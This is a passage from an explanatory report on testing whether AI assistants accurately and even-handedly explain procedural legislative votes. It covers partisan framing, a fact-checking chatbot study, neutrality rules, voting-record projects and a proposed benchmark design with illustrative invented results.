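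When a word like "but" joins two facts, their order affects how the sentence sounds. "They blocked the request, but a similar bill was waiting" sounds like a defense, while "A similar bill was waiting, but they blocked the request" sounds like an accusation. Phan and colleagues include this technique in their list of 38 ways to slant an answer. An assistant could use either sentence, as long as it didn't reserve the first for one party.

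The swap can reveal bias that no single answer would. If an assistant mentioned the waiting bill only when Democrats had voted no, each answer might be accurate, but the pair would be biased. But if an assistant wrongly told both readers that the council had voted to keep the images legal, the swap wouldn't reveal the error, because the assistant would have treated the parties identically.

Real votes rarely mirror each other this closely. Tammy Baldwin's vote against cloture helped keep one bill off the Senate floor, while Susan Collins's vote to proceed helped bring another to the floor. An assistant should apply the same standard to both votes, but giving them the same explanation just because one senator is a Democrat and the other a Republican would be inaccurate.

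### Whether adding context takes a side

One could object that nobody can choose context neutrally. Mentioning the pending bill helps Maine's Democrats, and mentioning the gap in state law that frustrated the police helps their critics. Tam argues more generally that decisions about framing reflect values whether or not anyone intends them to.

But leaving the context out is also a choice, and it usually favors whoever wrote the post. Phan and colleagues count omitting the background needed to understand an event as a form of manipulation. An assistant can limit its discretion with a rule that applies regardless of party, such as including any fact that would probably change what a reader concludes from the vote. Under that rule, the answer should include both the waiting bill and the gap in the law.

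People will still disagree about what would change a reader's mind, so the objection rules out any claim to perfect neutrality. It is a much weaker argument against naming the motion, because a reader who doesn't know the motion can't tell what the vote decided.

Another objection concerns how corrections are split between the parties. Suppose an assistant checks 50 posts from each party and corrects 30 from one and 15 from the other. The first party will call the assistant biased, and the assistant's defenders will reply that the first party posted more misleading claims, but the totals are consistent with both explanations.

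Requiring an assistant to fault equal numbers of posts from each party would be a mistake, because it would have to ignore misleading posts from one party or find fault with accurate posts from the other. An imbalance in claims about votes can also have innocent causes. The majority usually moves to table proposals and the minority usually moves to recommit bills, so the accusations each party can make depend on who controls the chamber. For example, Republicans based the Iron Dome ads on a motion to recommit while they were in the House minority.

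But "they mislead more" can't be a complete defense, since a biased checker would say the same. Phan and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models to be truthful can itself make them lean left. Researchers can settle the argument by checking the assistant's corrections, and the posts it let pass, against the record and by testing whether its answers change when the party labels do.

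### Corrections from a chatbot on the other side

Even a fair correction does little good if readers reject it because they think the assistant favors the other party. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this with 705 US adults in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot by restricting its news sources and telling it to reflect one side's principles. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each, and rated them again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one.

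| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, rated true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, rated false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, rated unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, rated false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, rated true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, rated unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

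The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, participants were slower to trust a true headline far from their own politics when the chatbot also seemed politically distant from them. The researchers found no such effect for false headlines. This is good news for assistants because it suggests that many people will accept a correction that hurts their own side.

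Worryingly, people also followed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly rated a true headline false, trust fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Participants often missed these errors, which casts doubt on the idea that readers' approval will keep assistants accurate. It also means that a model could pass every test of neutrality and still mislead voters of both parties.

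Unnecessary hedging may also be harmful. In the first experiment, calling true headlines "unverifiable" lowered trust in them, though this result did not replicate in the second experiment.

The left-leaning chatbot rated 88% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and the type of headline, and the right-leaning one rated 80% to 91% correctly. He and colleagues attribute the chatbots' accuracy partly to the sources each could use, and both also had to cite fact-checkers where possible. An assistant restricted to one side's news sites could do worse on a vote that only the other side's sites had covered. The headlines were all either true or false, so the experiments don't show how people react when an assistant tells them that a literally true post is misleading.

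### Federal rules on neutral AI

AI companies have both political and commercial reasons to score well on neutrality. When Anthropic published its test in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The main federal requirement is a July 2025 White House order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Stray and colleagues (May 2026) describe as requiring "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors. Agencies can change their purchasing guidance without a new order, so contractors would need to check the current terms.

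The order applies to AI that the government buys and doesn't govern what a company's public chatbot says about a roll call. It also requires truthful answers to factual questions, so a contractor couldn't satisfy it just by scoring high on even-handedness. An assistant that hedged about what Maine's council had voted on might sound neutral but would fail the truthfulness requirement.

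## What a direct test of procedural explanation would measure

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test whether models can tell procedural votes from substantive ones and explain the difference to a reader. The closest thing is a labeling step in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026), which used Gemini 3 Flash to process transcripts of more than 25,000 city council meetings in California. The model labeled each vote "final" if it settled the matter, "procedural" if it advanced or delayed the matter without settling it, and "unclear" if the transcript didn't show which.

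To check the labels, a human coder read seven of the meetings and followed the same instructions. The coder and the model both recorded a vote on 50 issues and chose the same label for 45 of them. When they disagreed, the model had typically overread slightly, answering "final" where the coder answered "unclear".

Agreement of 90% is encouraging, but with only 50 votes the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The check also doesn't show how many of the 50 votes were final, so a program that always answered "final" might have done nearly as well. The instructions put tabling under "procedural", which is reasonable for a council that tables an item until its next meeting. In Congress, tabling an amendment kills it, so the same label could lead a reader to expect the amendment to come back. The model also never had to judge a claim about a politician.

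Other tests use parliamentary material for different purposes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' positions on motions with the votes of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models predict how members of the European Parliament voted. *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy* (2026) uses language models to rate how procedural statements are on a scale from 0 to 4, but the ratings cover speech, not votes.

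Scores from related tasks can't replace a direct test of procedural explanation. Devasier and colleagues' system could match a claim to the right bill without identifying the motion. Gaikwad and colleagues asked about the text of bills. The Forum AI study that Bloomberg Government covered tested chatbots with more than 3,100 questions on subjects including healthcare and foreign affairs. Averaging these results would produce a number that looks precise but doesn't measure how accurately models explain procedure.

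### How voting-record projects choose votes

Publishers of voting records already have to decide which votes are informative to the public. Vote Smart, a US nonprofit, looks for votes that help show where a member stands and that anyone can understand. According to its *Key Votes* page, Vote Smart generally uses the final reading in each chamber, although many procedural votes come earlier. It also summarizes the version of the bill that members voted on, which would prevent confusion like that over S. 1383, the veterans bill that became an elections bill.

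Its list for Maine is messier than the rule suggests. It includes at least 13 votes on "ought not to pass" reports, where a yes vote opposes the bill. Two entries give a tally without naming any motion. Another records a 2008 attempt to override a veto, which failed despite a 94–49 majority because it needed two-thirds. An assistant could easily misread any of these, so they would make good test items.

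TheyWorkForYou, a British site run by the charity mySociety, scores MPs more broadly, on "votes that do things", which include moving a bill between stages and setting the timetable for a debate. Absences and motions that only express an opinion don't affect the score. The site aims to record an MP's effect on the country, so a reluctant vote counts the same as an enthusiastic one. That is a sensible way to measure impact, but a reader who sees "consistently voted against" may still think it describes the MP's beliefs.

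| Project | Votes it features | What it leaves out or plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Vote Smart | Mostly final readings | Most votes on admitting, taking up or tabling a bill |
| TheyWorkForYou | Votes that use Parliament's powers | Statements of opinion and absences |
| HowTheyVote.eu | Votes on a text as a whole | Votes on amendments and the agenda |

HowTheyVote.eu identifies "main votes" from the wording of the European Parliament's records, and warns that it may miss some. Members can also correct their votes afterwards, and these corrections appear in the official minutes but not on HowTheyVote.eu. A test that relied on the site could therefore mark an accurate answer wrong.

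Decisions without a recorded vote are harder still. In 2026 the House of Commons agreed, without a vote, to compel the release of documents about the Labour politician Lord Mandelson. mySociety's *TheyWorkForYou voting summaries update* (2026) calls this "hugely significant" but adds no entry for it to MPs' records, because agreement without a vote doesn't show what each MP thought.

The choice of rule matters less for an MP's whole record than for a single vote. In 2024 TheyWorkForYou stopped scoring most votes that didn't use Parliament's powers. According to mySociety's *Improving the focus of TheyWorkForYou's voting summaries* (2024), 82% of MPs' scores on particular policies stayed the same or kept the same direction, and only about 120 out of 80,000 reversed. But a viral post is usually about a single vote, so no other votes balance a misleading one. A benchmark built from these projects'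 featured votes would miss many of the motions that cause confusion, so its builders should start from the full roll-call records.

### What one test item would contain

The post about Tammy Baldwin shows what an item needs. The last three rows are the reference answers.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Baldwin "voted against a stock trading ban" |
| Official record | US Senate, 30 September 2026, cloture on the motion to proceed to H.R. 7008, 53–47, Baldwin voting no |
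| Governing rule | Cloture normally needs 60 votes |
| Motion | Whether to end debate on taking up the bill |
| Effect | The motion failed, which kept the bill off the floor |
| Inference | She helped to block this bill, but the vote alone doesn't show what she thinks of a ban |

The test should give the model only the post and an ordinary question, such as "Is this true?" Graders can then check whether its answer covers the motion, the effect and the inference. Asking about each one directly would make the test too easy, since models in the election audits often left out a rule unless someone asked about it.

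The test should include some accurate claims, such as that 51 Republican senators voted to block an amendment on the Epstein files, and some claims about votes on final passage. If every item were a misleading post about a procedural vote, a model could score well by always replying that the vote was only procedural.

Four labels would cover most of the serious mistakes. For the Baldwin item, they might look like this:

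| Error | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong vote found | "The bill passed 232–198, with Baldwin opposed." (That was the House vote.) |
| Overreading | "True. Baldwin opposes a ban on stock trading." |
| Over-correction | "The vote was procedural and had no effect on the bill." |
| Invented motive | "She voted no because she wanted a stricter ban," with no statement from her to support it |

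When an answer contains several of these errors, graders should record them all but count only the earliest one in the table towards the totals, because a model that explains the wrong vote will probably get the rest wrong too. Graders also need a label for mistakes not in the table, such as reporting that a motion with 53 votes succeeded.

The labels describe what went wrong, but developers also need to know why. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) diagnosed the errors ten models made on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again with search turned off and the correct government page supplied. If the model failed again, they concluded that it had misunderstood the page. If it succeeded, they checked whether it had originally searched and whether it had found that page.

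The model hadn't searched or hadn't found the page with the answer in an average of 72.1% of failures. Misunderstanding accounted for only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failures. It would probably be more common with procedural votes, because explaining Baldwin's vote takes the roll call, the Senate's rule and the text of the bill, whereas a single page answers each CIVI question. Rerunning failed items with all three documents would help separate poor searching from poor reasoning.

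### Pairs that differ only in party

A test of even-handedness needs paired items, but researchers can't make a pair just by relabeling Baldwin as a Republican, because her actual party may be in the model's training data and the model can look it up.

The paired items therefore need an invented legislature with invented members. The model would receive a file with the chamber's rules, the bill and several roll calls, so it would still have to pick out the right vote. The accused member is a Democrat in one version and a Republican in the other. Everything else tied to party must also switch, including the sponsor's party, the majority party and the politics of whoever posted the claim. Each version should go to the model in a separate conversation.

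The bill should concern something that members of either party might plausibly oppose. A Republican who votes against a voter-ID bill is more surprising than a Democrat who does, so a model could have good reason to treat the two differently. Both versions of an item should also use the same name for the policy. TheyWorkForYou gives the example of a British housing policy that opponents called the "bedroom tax" and supporters called the "under occupancy charge".

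Researchers should then report two numbers. Accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right. The gap is the difference between its accuracy when the accused member is a Democrat and when the member is a Republican. With n pairs, the gap is

G = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of pairs in which the model gets only the Democratic version right, and c the number in which it gets only the Republican version right. Its 95% margin of error is approximately

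1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Invented items can't measure how well a model searches, so the test would also need real claims, like the one about Baldwin, scored separately.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two models each answer 200 items, arranged in 100 pairs. All the results below are invented.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both versions right | 65 | 60 |
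| Pairs with only the Democratic version right | 10 | 25 |
| Pairs with only the Republican version right | 10 | 5 |
| Pairs with neither right | 15 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 75% ± 7 points | 75% ± 7 points |
| Gap between parties | 0 ± 9 points | 20 ± 10 points |

Both models get 150 answers right, so they would tie in a ranking by accuracy. But Model B is right 85% of the time when a Democrat is accused and only 65% of the time when a Republican is. Its true gap is probably between 10 and 30 points. Model A shows no gap in the test, but its true gap could still be up to about 9 points in either direction.

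(The margin on accuracy treats each pair as a unit, because a model that misunderstands a motion will often miss both versions. Treating the 200 answers as unrelated would give a margin of 6 points, which is too small.)

The wrong answers reveal more:

| Invented errors | A, Democrat accused | A, Republican accused | B, Democrat accused | B, Republican accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vote found | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
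| Overreading | 4 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Over-correction | 13 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Invented motive | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 15 | 35 |

Model A tends to dismiss procedural votes whichever party is involved. Its developers might fix this by training it further on what each motion does. Model B mostly accepts accusations against Republicans and tends to excuse Democrats. Treating the parties differently is a much more serious fault in an assistant that voters rely on.

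A model can be biased even if its accuracy gap between the parties is zero. Suppose 20 of Model A's 25 errors about Democrats had been over-corrections and 20 of its 25 errors about Republicans had been overreadings. Most of its errors would have favored Democrats or hurt Republicans, but the gap would still have been zero. Researchers should compare the parties on each type of error as well as on overall accuracy.

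A smaller test would make these differences much harder to detect. With 79 unpaired items, the number of voting claims that Devasier and colleagues collected, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. If researchers arranged 78 of the items in 39 pairs, Model B's gap of 20 points would have a margin of error of 16 points, and they could easily miss a real gap of 10 points.

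By the same arithmetic, the system's score of 7.6% on those 79 claims is consistent with a true accuracy of about 4% to 16%. That range includes GPT-4o's 4.4% without any records, so the test was too small to show that the records helped. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many claims.

### What could make the scores misleading

A model may have read the answers during training. The 79 claims, for example, are old enough that a current model could have memorized PolitiFact's verdicts. To prevent this, test builders could use votes held after the model's training ended and block fact-checking sites during the test. They should also finalize the questions and reference answers before seeing any model's output, as Gaikwad and colleagues did.

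Another precaution is to remove the evidence and see if the score falls. When *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* withheld the debate speeches, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting votes fell from about 84% to around 50%, close to guessing. This suggests the model had been using the speeches and not just remembering the votes. If a model could explain a roll call just as well without the record or the rule, it would probably be relying on memory.

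A test made up mostly of famous votes in Congress could also overstate how well models explain less familiar legislatures. In CIVI, average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones. The change ranged from a 22.5-point drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a slight improvement for GPT-5.4, both older models. Liu and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because local sources are scarce in training data, but they didn't test this.

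Gaikwad and colleagues faced a similar imbalance among policy topics. They gave every topic at least six questions and distributed the rest in proportion to the square root of the number of bills on each topic. If Congress had 900 suitable votes and a state legislature had 100, proportional sampling would produce nine congressional items for every state item, while square-root sampling would produce three. The test should still report results separately for each legislature, because an overall average would hide the fact that a model understands only the US Senate.

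Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often have another model do it, but that model makes its own mistakes. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated government meetings, used a GPT-based grader to judge whether an excerpt contained a vote. The grader matched individual human labels about 89% of the time, but recognizing a vote is much easier than recognizing an invented motive.

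If a grader judged 89% of answers correctly and its mistakes were unrelated to party, Model B's accuracy would appear to be about 70% instead of 75%, and its gap between parties would shrink from 20 points to about 16. A grader with its own political bias could be worse, because it could create a gap that didn't exist. People should therefore check a random sample of the grades with the model names and party labels hidden.

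Human graders need checking too. In the council study, the human coder recorded a Santa Barbara vote as four in favor, none against and three abstaining, while the model recorded it as 4–3. Martin and Venugopal looked up the official minutes and found that the model was right.

The test also needs a human score for comparison. In CIVI, five people with unlimited time and a search engine averaged 93%, against 78% for the best model. The five were volunteers from the researchers' networks, so other people might do worse. Ordinary readers could struggle much more with cloture than with a question about government benefits. An assistant with a mediocre score might still be useful if its users would do worse without it.

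The hardest problem is that some reference answers will be open to dispute. Experts can usually determine what a motion was and what it did, but even professional fact-checkers often disagree about how fair a claim is. Liu and colleagues kept only the questions that both reviewers accepted, about 94% of the total. This filter works well for questions about fees and deadlines, but in a test of procedural votes it could remove the most important questions, such as whether Maine's five Democratic leaders "voted against" a ban on AI-generated abuse images.

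It would be better to keep these items, report their results separately and accept more than one answer. For the Maine vote, graders could accept either reading of the no votes but reject any answer that claims to know what the five members thought of a ban. Each reference answer also needs a date, because an answer from November 2025 could not have mentioned that a similar bill became law the following April.
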